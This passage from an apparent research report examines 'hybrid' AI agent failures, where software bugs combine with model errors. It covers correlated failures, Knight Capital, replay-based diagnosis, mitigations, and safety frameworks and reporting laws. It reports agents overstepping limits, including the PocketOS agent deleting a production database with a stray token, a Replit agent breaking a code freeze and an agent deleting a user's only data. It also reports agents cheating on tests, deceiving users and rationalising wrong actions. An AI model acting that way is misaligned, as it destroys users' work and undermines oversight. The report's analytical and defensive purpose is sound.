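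This matters even if only part of the risk is shared. If just a tenth of each agent's 0.1% daily risk of failure comes from a common cause, all 1,000 agents still fail together about once every 10,000 days. Across many companies running this many agents, such failures would not be rare.

Wang and colleagues accidentally found an example of how one gap in a harness can account for many apparently separate failures. In 26 of 58 failed runs (45%) by one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then gave a final answer that no agent had written. None of the 126 failed runs by a different system ended this way. The 58 runs were selected because they failed, so the 45% is not the system's general failure rate.

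Copies of an agent also share a model. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running a task again, or asking a second copy to check the first, therefore gives less protection than the step formula implies.

In a hybrid failure, many agents may share both the bug and the model. If an address-book connector starts returning empty lists marked as successes, every agent that uses it is affected, and agents with the same model may well respond the same way. In the airline test described earlier, all five models used the wrong return date in every run, so even mixing models would not have helped. Differences in users' requests and in random sampling would usually produce some variety in how agents respond, though the size of that effect is unknown.

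### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody planned for. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

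Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The trained operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Their mistake was similar to that of an agent that trusts a false confirmation. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can create new ways for a system to fail by making it more complex.

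Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that seemed to contradict this. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet serious accidents are rare. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small errors, and a willingness to let whoever knows most make the decision, even if that is a junior sailor stopping a landing on a carrier.

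Neither side has settled the matter. A few decades without a disaster is weak evidence about very rare events, as the example of the thousand agents with a shared bug shows. Perrow's theory is hard to test because researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many dangerous near misses and judged that they fitted Perrow's view better, although none had led to an accidental nuclear war.

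Agentic products can have both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. A model can connect parts of a system that no programmer linked, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token from an unrelated file. The agent's deletion was also too fast for anyone to intervene. But designers can partly control how tight the coupling is. Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to notice and undo a deletion without making the system much more complex.

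### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A software fault can spread far with no AI involved. Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, describes the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

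Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 its programmers wrote new code reusing the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

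When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes.

None of the earlier changes had caused trouble alone. The old code did nothing until the flag started it, and a working counter would have stopped it after it filled each order. This is a positive interaction between software faults, and it fits Perrow's account of small faults that combine unexpectedly.

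Knight's staff made the problem worse while looking for its cause in the live system. They reasonably guessed that the newest change was to blame, so they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight. The SEC does not estimate how much of the loss removing the code caused.

The case also supports the researchers who emphasise good organisation. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and no one acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly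 $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on data left over from a test. It had fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send faulty orders.

### What a catastrophe would require

If a hybrid failure is to cause many deaths, or cripple an essential service for months, a bug and a bad decision are not enough. A rough estimate of the lasting damage is

damage = affected agents × harmful actions per agent per hour × lasting damage per action × hours until someone stops them

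The terms multiply, so the total stays small if any one of them is close to zero. At Knight, only the speed was extreme. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so stopping the router after five minutes might have limited the loss to around $50 million.

A fault would probably reach a very large number of agents only through a shared provider, such as the company that serves the model or runs a popular connector. This already happens on a smaller scale. In 2025, for example, a routing bug at Anthropic reached about 30% of Claude Code's users.

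Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, and 75% of them were irreversible. In one run that the evaluation scored as solved, the agent freed space on a full disk by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks.

The agents would also need access to critical systems, such as power grids, payment networks or hospitals. Little evidence exists about how agents fail in these systems. In 92 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the agents did not touch any shared or outside system. The documented accidents come mostly from offices, software companies and tests.

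Finally, detection would have to be slow compared with the damage. Here the evidence is more worrying. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, so someone who checked only that step would have seen nothing wrong.

None of the incidents described so far met all four conditions.

| Incident | Shared by many copies | Irreversible | Critical system | Time until detection or a first fix |
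|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude serving bugs, 2025 | Yes | No such case reported | No such case reported | About a month |
| Asana, 2025 | Yes, about 1,000 customers | Yes, if anyone read the data | No | About five weeks |
| PocketOS, 2026 | No, one agent | Apparently not | Only for the car-rental firms | By the next morning |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Seven runs | Partly | No | Months for the January run |
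| Knight Capital, 2012 | One server, then eight | Yes, over $460 million | Stock market, for 45 minutes | Minutes |

The conditions also partly offset each other, because a fault that reaches many people can be reported by many people. If 1,000 users are affected and each has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the problem within an hour, the step formula gives a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, that nobody does. Having many users offers much less protection when the fault leaves no visible sign, as with Asana's five-week exposure, or when engineers can't connect the reports to a cause, as with the Claude serving bugs.

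Releasing a change gradually can limit the number of affected agents, but only if the fault appears during the early stages. Knight installed its new code over several days, starting on 27 July, but the missing copy did no harm until 1 August, when the first orders with the reused flag arrived. Anthropic's caching bug affected only idle sessions, so a gradual release would have exposed it only if some early users took long breaks and someone examined what happened afterwards.

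## Finding the cause of a hybrid failure and designing against the next one

Knight Capital's engineers made the firm's losses worse because they guessed wrong about the cause. An agent's failures are even easier to misdiagnose, since the agent may behave differently each time it runs and the model will readily generate its own explanation, which may be wrong.

### Why the cause is hard to find

An engineer usually starts by reproducing the failure, but an agent may succeed on the second attempt even though nothing has been fixed. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs by coding agents, putting each configuration through 500 programming tasks ten times. A configuration's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst rounds. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should make the software always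 pick the most probable token. Their figures imply that five attempts at the same task would include both successes and failures on 37% of tasks for an agent built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, and on 27% for one built on the stronger Devstral 2.

Because of this, even a fairly large effect takes many runs to detect. Suppose a bug lowers an agent's success rate from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs nearly 400 runs with the bug and as many without it.

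In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how runs differed when six older models each attempted 19 office-style tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, tool order scored 0.87 and arguments 0.69. Differences in arguments did not predict failure in that test. They could matter more in a product with a bug, because a search for "Berg" might trigger a fault that a search for "Anna Berg" avoids. In *ContractBench* (2026), runs still differed under a simulated clock and controlled randomness, mostly in tasks with tight expiry times or rate limits. Expired tokens and stale caches create similar conditions, so some hybrid failures may be especially hard to reproduce.

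A software bug can also make a model seem worse. People who complained about Claude's answers in 2025 could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or misrouted their requests. Users can also mistake a model error for a bug, as when a model invents a project and the user suspects a data leak.

Asking the model what happened seldom establishes the cause of a failure. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify a teenager's answer, then revealed the correct answer and collected their explanations. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and often blamed its own stereotyping, but it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the answers blind. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models had to explain another system's demonstrably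 wrong actions. They justified the actions in 16, 16 and 19 of 20 cases.

The "confessions" of the Replit and PocketOS agents are therefore mainly useful for suggesting where to look. Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, because it could have influenced the action. But *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) points out that written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

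### What bug reports show about agent software

For *When Agents Fail* (2026), Islam, Ayon and colleagues manually reviewed 4,341 posts and code samples and kept the 1,268 that described a relevant bug in enough detail. Most of these (951) came from Stack Overflow, and the rest came from GitHub and Hugging Face's forums. Two doctoral students independently labelled the Stack Overflow and GitHub cases, and a moderator settled any disagreements that remained after discussion. The table gives the three most common types of bug and some of their effects.

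| | Stack Overflow (%) | GitHub (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Type: faulty program logic | 22.6 | 30.2 |
| Type: library or API | 18.8 | 16.7 |
| Type: configuration | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Effect: crash | 60.6 | 47.0 |
| Effect: wrong output | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Effect: silent failure | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Effect: unknown | 6.6 | 27.0 |

Islam and colleagues also built an agent to label bugs automatically and tested it on the Hugging Face posts. It matched 39.4% of the human labels when given only the original post, and 59.3% when also given the replies containing the solution. So a description by the person who hit the bug often wasn't enough for the agent to classify it.

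In March 2026, Shah and colleagues published a taxonomy based on 13,602 closed reports and merged fixes from 40 popular Python projects. They took a random sample of 385 faults, in proportion to each type of project, and derived their categories from the reports. The largest group, with 155 faults, concerns infrastructure, such as installation and error handling. Another 86 concern the agent's reasoning and control, 67 its context and memory, and 62 its tools and outside services.

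The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%), changes in the outside software a project depends on (21.9%) and difficulty managing state (14.1%). These are shares of the 361 root causes in the published counts, which don't cover the full sample. Strange agent behaviour, such as repeated steps or lost context, was the symptom in only 24 cases, and half of those came from problems with state. Of 145 practitioners surveyed, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had seen. One wanted a clearer category for output that looks correct but is logically wrong, which describes many hybrid failures.

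Neither study measures harm. Only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications, and the Stack Overflow posts peaked in 2023, when many people were building their first agents. Companies like Asana keep their bug reports private. Public reports rarely give the number of people affected or what they lost, and a single root-cause label doesn't show whether the model made the damage worse.

Someone also has to notice a bug before reporting it. On Stack Overflow, reports of crashes outnumber reports of silent failures by about 38 to 1. If programmers were 25 times as likely to report a crash, the true ratio would be only about 1.5 to 1. The figure of 25 is hypothetical, but some such bias is very likely because a crash stops people's work.

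### The records an investigation needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate individual incidents. They borrow from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators expect an accident to have a chain of causes, and look for three kinds:

- System factors stay the same across uses of the product. They include training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the harness.
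- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or outdated information.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour and don't assume that a model thinks like a person.

These categories don't separate bugs from model errors. System factors, for example, include both training data, which shapes the model, and the harness, which is conventional code. An investigator can use the framework to list possible causes, but still needs the counterfactual test to tell whether a failure is hybrid.

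To check the list, Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep three sets of records. Activity logs should contain the timestamped inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning. System records should give the exact versions and settings, and a history of changes. Tool records should cover each tool's version, permissions and errors, and its state before and after the agent used it. Public incident reports would include only the parts that aren't sensitive, and investigators could request the rest.

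Privacy limits how much log data is kept, because logs may contain customers' documents. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing under its agreements with some business customers. Asana's data exposure lasted about five weeks, so a 30-day limit would have erased the earliest records before anyone knew to look for them.

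### One wrong price, replayed

Suppose the consultant asks her office assistant to email a client the current price of a training course. The client receives last year's price, €4,000 instead of €4,600, and accepts it.

According to the logs, the price connector had failed to refresh its cache and returned an expired copy, with last year's date in one field. The model never mentioned the date in its reasoning. A recent update had also accidentally turned off the confirmation window for email. In the framework's terms, the old price is a contextual factor, overlooking the date is a cognitive error, and the missing window is a system factor. The logs establish that all three were present, but not how much each contributed to the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript isn't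 enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure.

An engineer can find out by replaying the run. She restores it to the moment before the model read the price, in a sandbox with a fake mail server so that the client doesn't get more emails. She then runs the agent from that point 100 times under each of several conditions. The results here are invented.

| Replay | Wrong price sent, out of 100 runs |
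|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 60 |
| The connector returns the current price | 2 |
| The connector returns the old price, but the agent has to look it up again before writing | 5 |
| Both changes | 1 |
| Only the confirmation window restored | 15 |

The second lookup represents a careful person who notices the date. It usually works because the price service has recovered by then. The last row requires people to review the drafts, and they may pay more attention in a test than at work.

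Repairing the connector prevents 58 wrong emails and the second lookup prevents 55, which adds up to 113 although only 60 went out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that this double-counting occurs whenever a failure needs two faults together, because removing either one prevents it. A fairer division uses the Shapley value, which averages a fault's effect over every order in which the faults could be added. Here the connector fault adds 4 emails when the model is careful (from 1 to 5) and 58 when it isn't (from 2 to 60), an average of 31. The model's error adds 1 email when the connector works and 55 when it doesn't, an average of 28. The two averages sum to 59, the whole increase from 1 to 60.

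*Causal Agent Replay* tests this method only on simulated agents with known causes, where the method gave two equally responsible steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45. The shares are also less useful than the table for deciding what to repair, because they split the blame almost equally even though either repair alone would prevent nearly all the wrong emails.

The unchanged replays are needed because an agent may do better on a second attempt anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restored 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop and had 13 models each propose one replacement action per run. When the agent's original action was repeated at a random step instead, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. The paper therefore subtracted the success rate of an unchanged replay from the same step from every score. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points,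 though no difference between models was statistically significant. Five of the runs could not be repaired by any model. A successful replacement also shows only where a run could still be saved, which may be some steps after the first mistake.

The restored run must also match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed the differences. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a model and the final scores never changed, so it doesn't show how often such a mismatch would mislead a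 real investigation.

### Is the model rarely the bug?

In *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, Arthur retells nine incidents and concludes that the model is usually a "quiet bystander". The model clearly didn't cause two of them. LangSmith, a service for monitoring agents, went down for 28 minutes because a security certificate had expired after a month of failed automatic renewals. An upgrade to n8n, a tool for automating work, made it produce tool descriptions that both OpenAI and Anthropic rejected.

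Arthur is also right about priorities. Engineers can repair a permission or a cache in a few days, test the repair, and keep it when they switch models. Retraining a model takes longer and can change its other behaviour.

But Arthur's main argument is that every incident had a fix that didn't require a better model. This shows that better software could have prevented the harm, not that the model played no part. By the same reasoning, the price connector wouldn't be the bug behind the 55 wrong emails, because a second lookup prevents them. Arthur writes that Replit's agent had write access to production and concludes, "That is the entire incident." But many programmers have such access and still respect a code freeze. Arthur also cites an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Arthur attributes the error to a lack of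 limits on what the chatbot could promise, but a careful employee without written limits would have looked up the policy.

Nine selected incidents can't show what happens "rarely", and neither can the two bug studies, because those studies set out to find software faults.

If a team settles on a single root cause, it may leave the other in place. If the consultant's firm repairs only the connector, the model will miss the next old date that comes from a different source. If the firm only switches to a better model, the connector will keep supplying old prices to every agent that uses it. Anthropic's first diagnosis of its security tests, for example, mostly blamed operations. Companies also have an interest in which cause they name, as Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times showed.

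### When a bug gives the model false input

The evidence for the measures that follow comes mostly from single incidents and simulations, and it covers benefits better than costs.

Ownership checks keep one customer's data out of another's context, as they did in the MemLeak experiments. The server should check ownership each time it returns an object, even if the query has already filtered by owner. This requires an extra lookup, and developers have to define who owns shared documents.

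Marking results with their freshness and completeness helps against stale and partial data. A result might include the time of the last update, or a line such as "rows 1 to 500 of 1,000". Counting all the rows can be slow in a large database, and the marks add text to the context. The evidence that models use them is mixed, since three of five agents ignored the year on India's old census figure. The marks are more reliable if the harness acts on them, for example by blocking any email that quotes an expired price. Shah and colleagues recommend validating data right after the model produces it and before each tool call. That would catch many mismatched formats, but a format check would miss last year's price because its format is correct.

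Making requests safe to repeat prevents duplicate emails and payments after a timeout, and idempotency keys worked well for this in Li's simulations. The harness should create the key and keep using the same one if the task restarts. Yagubyan's results suggest that a second run will often word the same email differently, so a service that only compared the text would treat it as new. The service has to store keys and earlier results, and it will carry out any repeat that arrives after it has discarded them.

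Stopping when the state is uncertain prevents the agent from guessing. If a value is unreadable or it is unclear whether a payment went through, the harness pauses the task and gives the agent a way to report the problem. This option worked well for Anthropic's research model when the option was available early. Stopping leaves work unfinished and interrupts users more often, so the triggers need to be specific. Gurram's lightweight monitor, for example, often withheld correct answers.

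### When a bug lets the agent reach too far

Narrow permissions would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and an expired token would have been useless to the agent that found it. This report describes no controlled experiment that measures the benefit of these limits, but the mechanism is simple enough that the incident itself is good evidence.

The drawbacks are less obvious. Someone has to work out what each task needs, and will often find out by watching the agent fail. Expiring tokens also need renewal code, which can have bugs. Shah and colleagues describe a bug in Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, where simultaneous requests interfered with each other while renewing a token. Short token lifetimes may also make an agent less predictable, as the variation in *ContractBench* suggests.

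Developers should test isolation before every run. A small program inside the test environment tries to reach an outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The same program can check that a database is the staging copy and shares no storage with the live one. These checks take seconds and would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, where the outside connection was open from the start. The program can miss routes it doesn't try. Long runs need repeated checks because someone may change the network after the run begins.

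### When a bug removes a check

The easiest way to protect a confirmation window is to run an automatic test before each release. The test tries to send an email without approval and fails if the email goes out. In the price incident, this test would have caught the faulty update before the consultant used it.

Reversible actions limit the harm when a check fails. Deleted files can stay recoverable for a few days, as storage volumes now do at Railway, and outgoing email can wait a few minutes. These measures take extra storage and slow work down, and delay is sometimes the wrong choice, as when someone needs to remove a leaked password immediately. They also help only if someone notices the error in time, and the consultant would probably not have spotted the old price within a few minutes.

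A second model can review each irreversible action before it happens. Canale and Soulis tested five models in this role on 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure. The reviewer could replace one action per run and did not know how the run would end. With 5 points deducted for each intervention, the reviewers raised the success rate by 18.1 to 29.1 points. They also interfered with 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that were going well, mostly without harm. The best reviewer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote about 59,000 tokens per run, which would be expensive for a routine email. The agents under review were small models making unintentional mistakes in a simulated shop, so the gains could be smaller elsewhere.

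A model that could diagnose failures well could not always prevent them. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate on the 62 failures by 45.2 percentage points when it could study the whole run afterwards, but by only 30.6 when it had to intervene live. It often intervened early by making the agent read another document, and the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

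## Whether AI risk analyses neglect hybrid failures

Engineers can design against hybrid failures only if someone looks for them, but AI developers and governments have mostly looked for misuse and misalignment. Critics from safety engineering think this is a mistake. They could mean that hybrid failures have no name, that too few people analyse them, or that they deserve more effort than they get, and the evidence is different for each claim.

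### What the main documents cover

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. It groups the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, while a system that makes a mistake doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Most hybrid failures would not count as structural risks, because repairing a single connector is often enough to prevent the harm.

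The DeepMind researchers then put mistakes outside the paper's scope. They argue that a mistake involves no adversary, so standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work as well for AI as it does for people. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Their suggested remedies are more capable AI, keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes, software that checks whether an action is safe, and gradual deployment. They accept that real scenarios often mix their categories, and say future work should consider remedies for these mixtures. Their own grid example may be a hybrid failure, since they don't explain why the agent was unaware, and the cause could have been an out-of-date maintenance database.

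*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes mistakes as malfunctions, which it divides into reliability problems and loss of control. It warns that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together, and that some problems, such as outdated information, may appear only in real use. But its examples of tool-use failures are an agent that sent a private image to an outside service and failures of short-term memory, and it doesn't trace either to a broken tool. Going by its contents page, the report has 26 pages on malicious use, 8 on loss of control and 5 on reliability. Page counts are a crude measure of attention, but the order is the same as in the other documents.

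In their pages on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues also list how critical an agent's environment is, what the agent can access and what it is permitted to do. A misconfigured connector changes all three, but Bengio and colleagues discuss them as choices people make when they deploy an agent, not as settings that may be wrong without anyone knowing.

The companies' own frameworks mostly measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. The misalignment threshold covers systems that could carry out sabotage if directed towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently". "Inadvertently" describes how the system came to have the goal, so a faulty training process could count, but an agent that causes damage after reading a stale record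 would not. Anthropic also promises to disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards deviated from its earlier descriptions, which might include a test environment left open by mistake.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses the word "accidents" only for those involving dangerous materials. Its definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut a model down, which a harness could cause by failing to carry out a stop command. But OpenAI grades this risk in tiers based on the model's abilities, so a broken stop command would not move a model up a tier.

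OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also relies on capability thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise sets capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a model neared the critical threshold for hacking, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's later documents pay more attention to software. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out guidelines for technical safeguards and operations as well as for investigating misalignment. *Managing frontier AI risk* begins with containing research models in sandboxes, but its stated aim for released products is protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale".

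Europe's main document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to always assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists and to look for others. The AI Act mentions major accidents as an example of a systemic risk, and the code treats a model's access to tools and the degree of human oversight as sources of risk. Under these provisions, developers could include hybrid failures among the risks they assess, but they don't have to.

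The closest match is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, three US agencies that deal with technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity. "Super intelligence" is the US government's term for AI. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, whatever the agent intended. One of their examples is an agent exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". They also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

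This definition fits agents that exceed their limits, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database, but it fits poorly when a bug gives the model false input. If an airline's booking tool wrongly confirms a flight change and the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, the agent has done what its operator asked and stayed within its limits.

| Document | Category for accidents | Analyses faults in surrounding software | Threshold or test for such faults | Requires reports |
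|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues (DeepMind) | Yes, "mistakes", but out of scope | No | No | No, a research paper |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes, "malfunctions" | Briefly | No | No, a review of evidence |
| Samwald and colleagues (EU code) | Partly | Partly, as a source of risk | No | Yes, for serious incidents |
| Anthropic | No | Partly, as safeguards against sabotage | No | Only deviations from its safeguards |
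| OpenAI | Only for dangerous materials | When investigating incidents | No | Where the law requires it |
| DeepMind's framework | No | No | No | No specific duty |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Yes, for critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | Yes, for critical safety incidents |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes, "control incidents" and near misses | Yes, misconfigurations | Advises testing the controls | Voluntary |

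None of these documents sets a test that combines a software fault with a model's response to it. Such a test could require, for example, that an agent cause no irreversible harm when its tools return stale data. The fault-injection experiments with booking tools and revenue tables already use much the same method.

### Who has to report an accident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". Most of the definition depends on death, injury or a catastrophic risk being realised. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the reporting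 threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

SB 53 addresses software in one place, where it excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This excludes pure software bugs but not hybrid failures, because the model contributes to those by definition. Hybrid failures are missing from the reports because they have caused too little harm.

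New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as an incident if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. That might have covered a sandbox left open by mistake. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law much closer to California's.

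The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to listed harms, such as death or serious damage to property. The definition doesn't require proof that the AI system intended the harm. According to the law firm BCLP, the reporting deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, points out that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that the European rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons.

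These duties fall on the companies that develop models, but many hybrid failures happen outside those companies. The PocketOS deletion involved a car-rental software firm, a code editor and a hosting company. Anthropic made the model but had no control over the hosting company's tokens, and it might have learned of the deletion from the news. Even with a very low threshold, SB 53 would not have required the hosting company to explain why deletions through its API took effect immediately.

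Other laws fill some of this gap. European data-protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a leak of personal data, whether or not AI was involved, so a regulator can learn about an exposure like Asana's. But the regulator has no particular reason to ask what agents did with the data.

GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and independent investigations of the serious ones. This would probably help with hybrid failures more than a lower harm threshold would, because a near miss can involve both the bug and the model's bad decision, with only luck or a third safeguard preventing harm. However, agents hit faulty tools constantly, so regulators would receive a large number of reports and need a way to pick out the few that matter.

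### How incident collections select their cases

People who argue about neglect often cite lists of incidents, but each list's entry rule affects what it can show. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions". METR grades each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. The list would exclude a case in which an agent destroyed even a large amount of data because it mistook a live database for a test copy.

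Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff chose the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. Two companies supplied the rest anonymously. Anthropic's reports account for nearly half of the list, which probably reflects how much the company discloses as well as how its models behave. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

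The rule makes sense for METR's purpose, which is to judge how close agents are to evading human control. But because the list contains only deliberate failures, it can't show what share of agent failures are deliberate. The rule also depends on a diagnosis that can change, as Anthropic's did after its security tests.

The OECD runs a monitor that applies a different rule, admitting events in which an AI system led to harm or plausibly could have. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, includes a machine-written explanation that the event qualified because the agent's "autonomous decision" harmed the company and its customers. The entry has fields for the type of harm, the industry and the AI system's task, but none for a contributing software fault. It mentions neither the token that allowed the deletion nor the missing delay.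 It also lists real estate as an affected industry, although PocketOS serves car-rental firms. Anyone counting causes from such entries should check them against the original accounts.

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated, without requiring proof that the model intended harm. This rule is broad enough to cover OpenClaw's attempt to delete a researcher's email and Cursor's invented login policy. But the database relies largely on published reports, and journalists rarely hear about cases where an agent silently used a stale record.

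METR's list therefore overrepresents deliberate acts, and the other two overrepresent visible, newsworthy harm. None of the three can show, for example, whether most agent failures are really software bugs. To show that, a collection would need to record separately whether a software fault contributed, whether the model contributed, and what evidence supports each answer. It would also need to include cases that users and companies reported before they knew the cause.

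### The case from system safety

Engineers have argued for decades that looking for one faulty part is the wrong way to explain accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, investigated the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Several of them died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors, but it was only a nuisance there because hardware locks stopped the beam when the settings were wrong. The designers of the Therac-25 removed those locks and relied on the software, which made the error deadly.

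In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson concluded that safety is a property of the whole system, and that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. She treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on an estimate of the state of the world and updates it from feedback. Accidents often happen because that estimate is wrong.

An analyst who uses her method first lists the losses to prevent, then diagrams what each controller controls and what feedback it receives. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about.

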